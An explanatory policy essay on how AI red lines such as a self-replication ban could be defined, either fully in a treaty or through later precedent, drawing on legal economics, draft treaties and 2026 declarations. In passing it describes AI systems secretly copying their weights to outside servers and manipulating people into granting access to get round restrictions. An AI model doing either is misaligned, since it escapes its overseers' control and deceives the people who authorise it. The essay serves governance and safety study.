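# Defining AI red lines: full codification in advance or case-by-case precedent

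## What an AI red line is and who can decide what it means

An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that the people who set it consider unacceptable whatever the benefit. One example is a ban on letting a computer program decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Under most AI regulation, a company assesses a risk, reduces it, documents what it did, and may then put its product on the market. With a red line, the only question is whether a given act falls under the ban.

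Negotiators can write the full definition of a prohibition into its text before anyone acts, which is called codification in advance, or ex ante specification. They can also adopt a general prohibition and let later decisions fill in its meaning, which is called case-by-case elaboration. Much then depends on the interpretive body, meaning whichever court, committee, commission or regulator interprets the existing text. The choice matters because people who fully agree that an AI system should not copy itself at will can still disagree about what counts as a copy.

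### Uses and behaviours

Red lines on uses restrict what people and organisations do with AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives several examples: delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system, social scoring (rating people on their conduct and treating them accordingly), and deceiving users into believing they are talking to a human. Some of these red lines already have official standing. The campaign notes that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The European Union's AI Act bans public social scoring.

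Red lines on behaviours restrict what the system itself does, whoever is operating it. *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's expert councils, lists self-replication, breaking into computer systems and advising on weapons of mass destruction. The system must not do these things even if a person asks it to. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams, even to help with a legitimate task.

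A ban on a use and a ban on a behaviour can address the same harm. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance of public places as an example. A ban on the use forbids the operator to try it but leaves the system technically able to do it. A ban on the behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not do it even when a user asks or tries to trick it. Sources can also disagree about the category, as with impersonation of humans, which the Global Call's organisers list under uses and Russell and his colleagues list under behaviours.

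Whether a red line restricts a use or a behaviour affects how early it needs to be defined. Russell and his colleagues expect governments to police uses mostly after the fact, by punishing violators, as they police other human conduct. For behaviours, they expect a mixture of penalties and requirements that apply before release. A developer who must show before release that a system will never do something needs to know by then what counts as doing it. This is a reason to define behavioural red lines early. It doesn't really apply to a ban on a use such as social scoring, because a court can look at what an agency did and decide whether it broke the ban.

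Some red lines are easier to define in advance than others. The OECD.AI post describes a method that sets one boundary within which conduct is definitely acceptable and another beyond which it is definitely unacceptable, then narrows the grey area between them through analysis and case studies until little ambiguity remains. Its hard case is a ban on "power-seeking", because a system that gathers more computing power to finish a harmless job is also, in a sense, increasing its power. Russell and his colleagues want a red line to be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere, but they concede that some of their own examples don't meet these criteria. Whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on who is asking and what they already know, and what counts as discrimination varies between countries.

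### Where things stand in December 2026

The Global Call opened on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. By the summer of 2026, more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations had signed it. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but they do not ask for any particular list. The organisers leave the definition of each line to what they call scientific-diplomatic dialogues. They also want any future treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee implementation. Such a body would have to interpret the list from the start, so the organisers are in effect asking for a mix of advance codification and case-by-case precedent.

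No such agreement appears to exist as of December 2026. The organisers had also outlined more modest goals for the same date, including a ministerial statement to launch treaty negotiations, but the two most prominent texts of the autumn do not seem to go even that far.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened governments and AI companies on 9 November 2026. The meeting ended with a declaration, published by the Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in more detail. Evaluators are to look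 at malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and at loss of control. Developers are to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their systems and set up a means of interrupting them. Governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

These are all duties to do something rather than prohibitions. By contrast, one of the Global Call's examples is a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately terminate after losing control of it, so a developer who could not guarantee termination would have to stop. The Paris signatories promise only to establish a shutdown mechanism, so a developer whose mechanism works badly has still kept the promise, though poorly, and can continue.

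Support for the Paris text is also partial. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six states (Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, as supporters. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, perhaps because its leader took part in the meeting. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but expected the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up.

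The other text is American, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company accepts four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

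One phrase in the accord comes close to a behavioural red line. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires the companies' controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The phrase doesn't specify whose intentions count, and a user may intend an intrusion that the developer would never have allowed. The accord gives no outside body the job of settling this. The companies are to meet and establish standards and best practices among themselves, so they interpret their own promise, at least until a legislature takes up the accord's suggestion that codifying these steps may one day make sense.

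Some governments want a different body to interpret red lines. In a joint statement at the UN on 22 September 2026, twenty states, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any globalist scheme to control AI.

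### An example clause

The Global Call's list includes a prohibition on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A shorter clause on the same model makes a convenient example:

> An AI system must not replicate itself without explicit human authorisation.

The clause is narrower than its model, the Global Call's wording. It forbids an act, while the Global Call forbids building a system capable of that act, so a developer could breach the Global Call's version with a system that had never copied anything. The clause also leaves out self-improvement, which is harder to define. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a December 2025 discussion of red lines among 76 experts in London, who noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems,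 and that any limit on this process looks arbitrary because it is continuous.

Self-replication is supposed to be one of the easier red lines to define. The OECD.AI post contrasts it with power-seeking because self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The example clause is therefore a fairly easy test, because a method that cannot settle what it means will do worse with manipulation or discrimination. Even so, much of the clause's meaning is still open.

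The word "replicate" has clear and unclear cases. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. If a system secretly copies its weights to an outside server and starts running there, nearly everyone would call that replication. It is less clear whether the word covers a system that divides up a large task by starting ten more instances of the same model on its developer's own servers, which is ordinary practice. The system might also copy its instructions and stored memory, but not its weights, to a different model, or train a smaller model on its own outputs. It is also unclear whether an attempt counts if a safeguard stops the system halfway through copying its weights.

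The human who authorises could be the user, the company that deploys the system, the developer that trained it, or a public authority. A user might tell an assistant to install itself on someone else's computer. The participants in London warned that capable models could get around restrictions by persuading or manipulating people into granting them access, and the clause as written does not exclude permission obtained this way.

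It is also unclear which kinds of approval count as "explicit." A company might have a standing permission in a configuration file that nobody has read for a year. An engineer might tell a system to keep a service running whatever happens, or approve a plan of two hundred steps in which the copying comes at step 140.

Another problem is that the grammatical subject of the clause is an AI system, which no court can fine. A treaty binds states, which would have to pass the duty on to developers or deployers. The clause does not specify whether a company is in breach when its system replicates despite careful safeguards.

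### Rules and standards

A rule is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes before people act. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a court applying it only has to find out how fast the car was going. A standard is a legal command whose content someone decides after people act, when judging the case. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court applying it must decide what care was reasonable on that road that day.

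The example clause sounds like a rule but works mostly as a standard. Drafters could make it more like a rule by specifying that no AI system may write a complete copy of its weights to any storage device unless a named employee of its developer has approved that copy in writing. An engineer could test for that, but could also see ways round it, such as making an incomplete copy that works almost as well. A judge applying the original wording could catch that evasion, but a developer could not know beforehand where the judge would draw the line. A rule tends to take more work to write than a standard but less to apply.

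### What later decisions can do

In many countries a standard grows firmer with use because lower courts follow higher ones. International law has no general equivalent. Article 59 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gives the Court's decisions "no binding force except between the parties and in respect of that particular case". If the Court held, in a dispute between two states over the example clause, that starting extra instances on a developer's own servers is not replication, no third state would have to accept that reading, and the same two states could contest it again in their next case. In practice the Court seldom abandons its earlier reasoning. In a 2008 case between Croatia and Serbia, it said it would depart from its settled case law only for very particular reasons. An earlier decision that courts follow in practice,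 although no law makes it binding, is called a de facto precedent.

The states that made a treaty can clarify its meaning more directly. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), interpreters must begin with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) also requires them to take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application, and any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement. The parties to a self-replication ban could therefore keep defining it after signature without amending the text, for instance by adopting a joint statement on how the ban applies to extra instances.

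In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as a later agreement on the meaning of the whaling convention, because not all the parties, and in particular not Japan, had supported them. If a majority of states tried to tighten an AI red line by resolution, the state with the most to lose would raise the same objection.

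A red line can acquire its meaning in these ways:

- Negotiators write the full definition into the agreement before it applies.
- An appellate tribunal rules on disputes, and later panels follow its reading.
- A committee of experts publishes general comments, which are non-binding readings of a human rights treaty that do not depend on any one case.
- The parties to a treaty settle questions of application in an implementing body, a commission that they create for the purpose.
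- States respond to incidents, and their practice shapes the reading of a treaty or forms customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required.
- Developers make threshold determinations, findings on whether their own models have reached a dangerous capability level, and other developers follow them.
- Regulators issue guidance on prohibitions that legislatures have already enacted.
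- A court gives an advisory opinion, its answer to a legal question outside any dispute between parties.
- A regulator gives an advance ruling, its answer to a single applicant who wants to know whether the law allows a plan before carrying it out.

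## What it costs to settle a definition now or later

Under all these arrangements, someone has to work out what a word such as "replicate" means. Negotiators who write a full definition do this once, in advance, for everybody, but some of their effort goes into situations that never come up. If they leave the word open, lawyers, engineers and judges work out part of its meaning each time an unclear case arises.

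In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of settling in advance what a law requires, through rules, with the costs of settling it later, through standards. Rules typically cost lawmakers more to draft, while standards cost more later, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging what they did. Kaplow also expects rules to influence conduct more, since people who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to act on it.

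Drafting a rule takes work once, but interpretation takes work in every case, so the value of a detailed rule depends heavily on how common the conduct is. A fixed speed limit is worth drafting because millions of people drive every day. For conduct that comes up twice in ten years, and differently each time, a detailed rule is mostly wasted effort.

### The comparison as an inequality

Kaplow's argument fits on one line. Codify in advance when

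> D < n × [(S + E) − (R + F)]

- D is the extra cost of drafting a full definition instead of a general prohibition.
- n is the number of cases that lawmakers expect while the definition is in use. A case is any occasion on which someone has to find out whether some conduct breaks the ban, even if it never reaches a court.
- S is the cost of working that out for one case under the general prohibition.
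- R is the cost of working it out for one case under the definition.
- E is the average cost of errors per case under the general prohibition. An error may let a harmful act through or stop a harmless one.
- F is the average cost of errors per case under the definition.

Suppose that fully defining self-replication would cost €20 million more to negotiate than the example clause as it stands. This figure and any derived from it are invented. In routine cases, a system divides up a task by starting more instances of the same model on its developer's servers. In unusual cases, a system might, for example, train a smaller model on its own outputs or talk a user into approving a copy.

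| Invented figures | Routine cases | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases (n) | 2,000 | 40 |
| Working out the general wording, per case (S) | €30,000 | €200,000 |
| Errors under the general wording, per case (E) | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Applying the definition, per case (R) | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Errors under the definition, per case (F) | €5,000 | €150,000 |
| Saving per case from the definition | €30,000 | €50,000 |
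| Total saving | €60 million | €2 million |

A definition for the routine cases would cost €20 million and save €60 million, so the negotiators should write it now. It would pay for itself after about 670 cases. A definition for the unusual cases would save only €2 million, so they should wait.

The cost of errors matters as much as the number of cases. A definition based on copying a file of weights would not cover a system that trains a smaller model on its own outputs, because the system copies no file. If errors of this kind cost more than €200,000 per unusual case, the definition would never save money, and each new case would add to the loss. The negotiators can instead define only the routine conduct and leave unusual cases to the general wording.

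A law's level of detail is a separate matter from when that detail is decided, as Kaplow stressed in both the 1992 article and a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*. A rule can draw fine distinctions and a judge can apply a standard crudely, although people often complain that rules forbid too much or too little. A ban that catches harmless backups is badly drafted, and a court that read "replicate" to cover every backup would make the same mistake several years later.

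### When the technology changes

The 2,000 routine cases might be spread over five years at 400 a year, which makes the saving €12 million a year. If a new way of running models made the definition useless after one year, and everyone then went back to the general wording, the definition would have saved €12 million at a cost of €20 million. At that rate, a definition is worth writing if it lasts more than twenty months.

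An outdated definition can cost more than a return to the general wording, because a treaty text usually stays in force until the parties amend it, and people have to keep applying it after it has stopped making sense. Suppose an outdated definition raises the cost of errors from €5,000 to €60,000 per case. Each year under it then costs €10 million more than the general wording would have. Over the same five years, the definition would have to stay accurate for a little more than three years to be worth its price.

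Cheap amendments favor settling the definition now. If a technical committee could update the definition each year for €3 million, negotiation and updates would cost €32 million over five years and save €60 million. So a short-lived technology is a reason to wait mainly where the text is hard to change.

### How precedent turns a standard into a rule

In the comparison so far, each judge starts from nothing. Kaplow points out that precedent changes this. Once a tribunal decides that extra instances on a developer's own servers are not replication, and later tribunals follow that decision, the standard becomes a rule on that point. The parties to the first case pay to work out the answer, and later parties can use it at almost no cost.

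Arguing and deciding such a case thoroughly might cost €3 million and settle one question. At that price, tribunals are cheaper than a €20 million definition if the routine conduct raises six questions or fewer, and the definition is cheaper if it raises seven or more. Waiting also avoids the cost of settling questions that never arise, and it lets tribunals decide on real facts.

However, everyone who acts before the first decision has to guess how the red line will be interpreted. No developer has much reason to volunteer as the first litigant, because its competitors would get the answer without paying for it. The saving also depends on later tribunals following the decision. International law does not generally oblige them to, so a state that dislikes the interpretation can reopen the question and make everyone pay to argue it again.

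### What regulators learn by waiting

Kaplow assumes that anyone willing to pay for the relevant information can get it, but often only the regulated firm knows what compliance would cost it. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that doesn't know these costs, using banks as the example.

Each bank can hold a high or low level of capital. A high level benefits the public by B and costs the bank either L or H, where L < B < H. The regulator wants only low-cost banks to hold high capital, but it must set one requirement for all banks and doesn't know how many are low-cost. With a rule, it must guess, and it should require high capital only if the expected share of low-cost banks is at least (H − B) / (H − L). With a standard, it announces that banks must take due care, watches what they do, and then sets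 the requirement. Banks that guessed too low must pay k to raise their capital, and those that guessed too high may pay k to reduce it.

In the paper's numerical example, L is 0.1, H is 1, B is 0.5, k is 0.05, and any share of low-cost banks is equally likely. The regulator expects half the banks to be low-cost, which is below the cut-off of about 0.56, so the best rule requires nothing new and yields a net benefit of zero. Under the standard, low-cost banks raise their capital and high-cost banks don't, so the regulator learns how many there are of each. The expected net benefit is 0.076 after subtracting the cost of the banks' wrong guesses. When Kotowski and colleagues make middling shares more likely, so that the regulator starts out less uncertain, the benefit of the standard falls to 0.046.

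This advantage disappears under two conditions, and frontier AI may well meet both. If adjusting later costs more than a low-cost bank would pay to comply at the start, all banks make the same opening move and the regulator learns nothing. If there is only one bank, it knows the regulator is watching and can deliberately hold little capital, counting on the regulator not to impose an expensive correction. A rule prevents this because the regulator commits itself before the bank moves. Most real markets lie somewhere between one firm and many, as Kotowski and colleagues note, but few companies can train the most capable models.

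In the example clause, the uncertain cost might be that of a system that logs every copy of a model's weights and holds it until a named person approves. Under the general wording, a large developer could install a weak system and let the regulator conclude that anything better was impractical. But the costs in Kotowski and colleagues' model can only affect which precautions the ban requires. They weigh a public benefit against a private cost, and a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it.

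### Who should fill the gaps

In *Incomplete Law* (2003), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu call a law complete only if it specifies every relevant application so clearly that nobody needs to interpret it. They argue that no general law can do this because it has to cover many people and last for many years, so lawmakers can only choose how it will be incomplete. A law may describe a harmful outcome without listing the acts that cause it, as accident liability law does, or it may list specific acts and miss some, as criminal law does.

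They illustrate the second kind with theft, which German law defined as taking an asset that belongs to someone else. In the late nineteenth century, people began connecting their homes to power lines without paying, and the German Supreme Court had to decide whether electricity was an asset. The court held that it was not and acquitted, because stretching the definition would have meant punishing people for something no law forbade. The legislature added a special offence in 1900. New York later adopted a broader offence, "theft of services", which covered both electricity and unpaid rides on public transport.

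A detailed ban on self-replication could fail in the same way. If it defined self-replication as copying weights and carried criminal penalties, a court might have to acquit a developer whose system had rebuilt itself by training a smaller model, even if everyone agreed that the ban was meant to prevent this.

Since gaps are certain, Pistor and Xu ask who should hold "residual lawmaking power", by which they mean the power to interpret a law, adapt it to new circumstances and extend it to new cases. Their answer turns on how fast the field changes, whether lawmakers can describe the harmful acts in standard terms, and how much harm falls on outsiders:

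- Legislatures should keep the power where standard descriptions are possible and it would be unfair to make law after the fact, as in criminal law.
- Courts should have it where conduct varies too much to describe and change is slow enough for case law to keep up. One example is the duty of company directors to act loyally towards shareholders.
- Regulators should have it where legislatures would have to amend the law too often and courts would act too late.

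Courts also have to wait for someone to bring a case, usually after the harm has occurred, whereas regulators can investigate on their own initiative. A companion paper, *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (Pistor and Xu, 2002), uses "deterrence failure" for the loss to society when a legal regime cannot deter harmful acts.

By these criteria, the example clause belongs with a regulator because copying weights is an identifiable act, the technology changes quickly, and an escaped copy could harm people with no connection to the developer. But states have not given any international body that power, and they would have to agree to create one. Pistor and Xu also assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to serve the public. They set aside corruption and capture (an industry gaining control of its regulator) as important but secondary.

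### From principles to rules in frontier AI

The same choice came up in AI regulation before the campaign for red lines began. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate every model for dangerous capabilities before release. It places the two on a spectrum, where each requirement can have a different position and move over time. It recommends that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. The regime would then probably become more rule-based.

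Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice, and most of them correspond to terms in Kaplow's inequality. Risks are poorly understood and change fast, so definitions go out of date and lead to harmful errors. Regulators lack expertise and access to information, which makes good rules expensive to draft. Developers can cope with uncertainty, so vague wording burdens them relatively little. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they recommend close oversight from the start. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

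Principles in this sense differ from Kaplow's standards in that companies first decide what a principle requires of them, and regulators then check whether their conduct is consistent with it. If a legislature enacted the example clause as a principle, developers would be the first to decide whether a standing permission in a configuration file counts as "explicit".

Schuett and colleagues describe a way to combine exact rules with case-by-case judgment. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Training compute is easy to check, but it is only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is itself a stand-in for risk. They therefore treat such thresholds as a first filter, followed by a detailed assessment of the models that exceed them. A self-replication ban could work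 similarly. An exact rule would require developers to report every copy of a model's weights that leaves their servers, and a general prohibition would be used to judge the reported copies.

Their advice mostly concerns duties to take precautions, but it allows some rules from the beginning. A ban on an identifiable act looks like a good candidate, and the list of prohibitions that the Global Call's organisers want would come close to this. The White House accord instead set out broad principles and had no regulator whose capacity could grow, so nothing in it would move those principles towards rules.

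### What the models leave out

Kaplow assumes a single lawmaker who can write any definition by paying for it. Treaty negotiators also need each other's consent, and sometimes they will all agree only to a vague word. Suppose the self-replication ban is worth €500 million to its parties, and insisting on a full definition lowers the chance of agreement by ten percentage points. The expected loss of €50 million adds to the cost of drafting. In the routine cases, the definition would then cost €70 million and save €60 million, so the negotiators should leave the clause as it is.

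Secrecy favours defining red lines in advance. Most copying of model weights, for example, happens inside a company's own data centres, where outsiders can't see it. Under a rule, a regulator that catches one violation in ten can make up for the missed ones by raising the penalty. According to *Legal Standards and Incomplete Monitoring* (2022), regulators often can't do this under a standard, so patchy monitoring leads to more violations under standards than under rules. This is probably because a huge fine for breaking a vague ban would also deter lawful conduct. Secrecy also undermines precedent, because tribunals can't rule on violations that nobody knows about.

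The inequality also treats errors as accidents and puts a price on them, though pricing makes little sense for losses that nobody can undo. A developer that wants to get round a definition will look for conduct its drafters missed, so errors under a published definition tend to grow as people study it. If one in ten of the 2,000 routine cases became a deliberate evasion that did €500,000 of harm, the total would be €100 million, more than the definition saves. Kotowski and colleagues leave avoidance out of their model by assuming perfect enforcement.

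Regulated firms can also influence a definition while it is being written. Lawmakers who want a specific rule typically depend on the firms for information, and Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, warn that firms may use this dependence to obtain rules that suit their private interests. This weakens the claim that rules are immune to strategic behaviour. A large developer that can't sway a regulator by installing flimsy controls can still help to write the definition, and developers know more about AI than almost anyone else involved.

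## Writing the full definition into the agreement

No AI treaty in force fully defines a red line, but some drafts do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one with fifteen articles and commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their draft bans developing superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

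### Numbers in place of judgment

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could apply that definition in time. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but they concede that no one can confidently predict this before training it. So they limit the amount of calculation instead, in floating-point operations:

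- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations is illegal.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10^23 operations.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared and monitored facility.

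Training that exceeds these limits without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The parties therefore only have to settle how many operations went into a model, not what it might have become. Because computers can do the same calculation at different levels of precision, the draft specifies two ways of counting operations and uses whichever gives the higher figure.

The limits on chips also help enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the lowest threshold, and two years to reach 10^24, where training becomes illegal. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the first threshold but would find it impractical to reach the second.

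Scher and colleagues want readers to treat these figures "only as guesses". By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. The limit is deliberately low, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The draft also restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities" on the way to superintelligence, a standard with no numerical threshold. A research division of the treaty's technical body decides what counts as significant, answers researchers' questions about the boundary, and proposes changes to it. Even a draft that tries to settle everything in advance needs a body to interpret this part.

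### Keeping a detailed text changeable

Negotiators can put numbers and lists in technical annexes, which the parties can revise more easily than the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues leave several definitions to future annexes, including the precise definition of an AI chip. They kept many numbers in the main text to make the draft more concrete, but would probably move these to annexes too. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly leaves each country to settle the details of its inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

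Treaties with annexes usually have a simplified amendment procedure that lets the parties make technical changes more quickly than changes to their basic obligations. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have used theirs to revise its lists of chemicals. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change a training threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

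Another device is tacit acceptance, under which a state that stays silent counts as agreeing. *Article XIV*, part of a similar draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it for amendments. A change recommended by that draft's council takes effect unless even one party rejects it within 90 days. Amendments are harder to block under the 1974 SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea. Most technical amendments to it take effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do.

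Both AI drafts also provide for a review conference every three years. Such conferences can keep an old text usable without amending it. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, but they have met every five years and sometimes agreed on how to carry it out. This method depends on consensus, so it is weakest when the parties disagree about what the text should mean.

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. The American–Soviet START treaty of 1991 had a fifteen-year term. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term that could be extended once by up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed to the extension only days before the treaty was due to expire in February 2021. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

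### Settling the limit now and its end later

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) combines a sunset clause with a delayed definition. He assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap training compute, and asks what would have to happen before they could safely raise the cap. None of the eight sets of treaties he surveys specifies conditions that would end the agreement entirely.

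He recommends a five-year term. The cap applies from the first day, and a new organisation spends the five years working out the conditions for relaxing it, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties then have to accept the conditions. If they can't agree, they may extend the arrangement by two years or end it. A state can leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events require it. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give signatories time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

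Finke takes the idea of settling conditions later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to do research before they accepted binding limits. He reverses the order because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

The two proposals differ most when the parties are deadlocked. Under Finke's, the cap expires if the parties cannot agree to extend it, so a state can end it by refusing every proposal. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, and loosening the cap requires the consent of both the United States and China, so deadlock keeps it in place. But deadlock also prevents the council from tightening the cap, which matters if developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing.

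### Reasons to define first

A numerical limit gives developers notice. Before it starts training, a company can work out from its plans whether a run will exceed 10^24 operations. Under a general ban on dangerous training, a cautious company might abandon harmless projects while a reckless one went ahead with dangerous ones.

Definitions in the text also let states know what they are consenting to. A government that ratifies a vague ban may later find that a court or committee has interpreted it to cover something the government would never have agreed to. Changeable annexes weaken this argument, and the draft by Scher and colleagues weakens it much further, because its amendments take effect as soon as the council's members agree. Every other party therefore accepts a text that the United States and China can rewrite together. *Article XIV* protects consent better because any party can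 block an amendment, though a majority of the council can still change specific definitions.

Exact wording leaves a powerful party less room to reinterpret its obligations. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of a number that prevents disputes over wording. An exact limit would matter a great deal in the system they propose. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council decides, and it can demand that a violator give up hardware or recommend "protective actions", which may include military strikes on data centres. Its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against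 itself. But neither could plausibly claim that a run of 3 × 10^24 operations was below the limit.

The need to test systems before release, already a reason to define behavioural red lines early, also comes up in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a Beijing meeting of scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. The statement calls for methods of testing each red line before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross it. It puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the red lines.

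The Beijing statement also contains a fuller version of the example clause. Under it, AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help, and copying includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". This settles one open question, since a system that trains an equally capable successor has replicated even if it copied no weights. A developer can start work on a test for exact copies straight away, but a test for similar systems has to wait until somebody decides how to measure similar abilities.

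### How definitions fail

The most obvious risk is that the definition will become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. On that trend, a legal training run of 10^24 operations three years after signature would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 operations at signature. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the council would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10^22 operations by the first review conference.

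The trend isn't smooth either. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would ban research into better algorithms largely for this reason. A definition that looked simple to apply therefore needs a much vaguer prohibition to protect it.

Definitions can also cover too much or too little. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs further work to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. But if they restricted it to machine learning, researchers might look for another route to superintelligence that technically fell outside the ban. Their training limit of 10^24 also leaves a gap, because developers can improve results by letting a finished model do more computation on each problem, which doesn't count towards the limit.

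Negotiations over detail can also take so long that the details are out of date by the end. The talks that led to START lasted nine years, with interruptions. If AI algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a compute limit that was right at the start of nine-year talks would be almost 20,000 times too high by the end. States may find it even harder to agree on the conditions for lifting a limit since, as Finke points out, they would have to agree on why they had adopted it. If one state worried mainly about rogue systems and another about unemployment, they would disagree about when the danger had passed.

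### What AI researchers think

Some of the people who build these systems share the doubts about exact definitions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

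Supporters and sceptics both thought red lines were hard to specify. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, while a score on a particular benchmark is easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes". A developer could cause the danger without crossing such a line, or could cross it harmlessly.

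Other objections concerned enforcement and timing. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A limit could also come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. One former company researcher defended rigid rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

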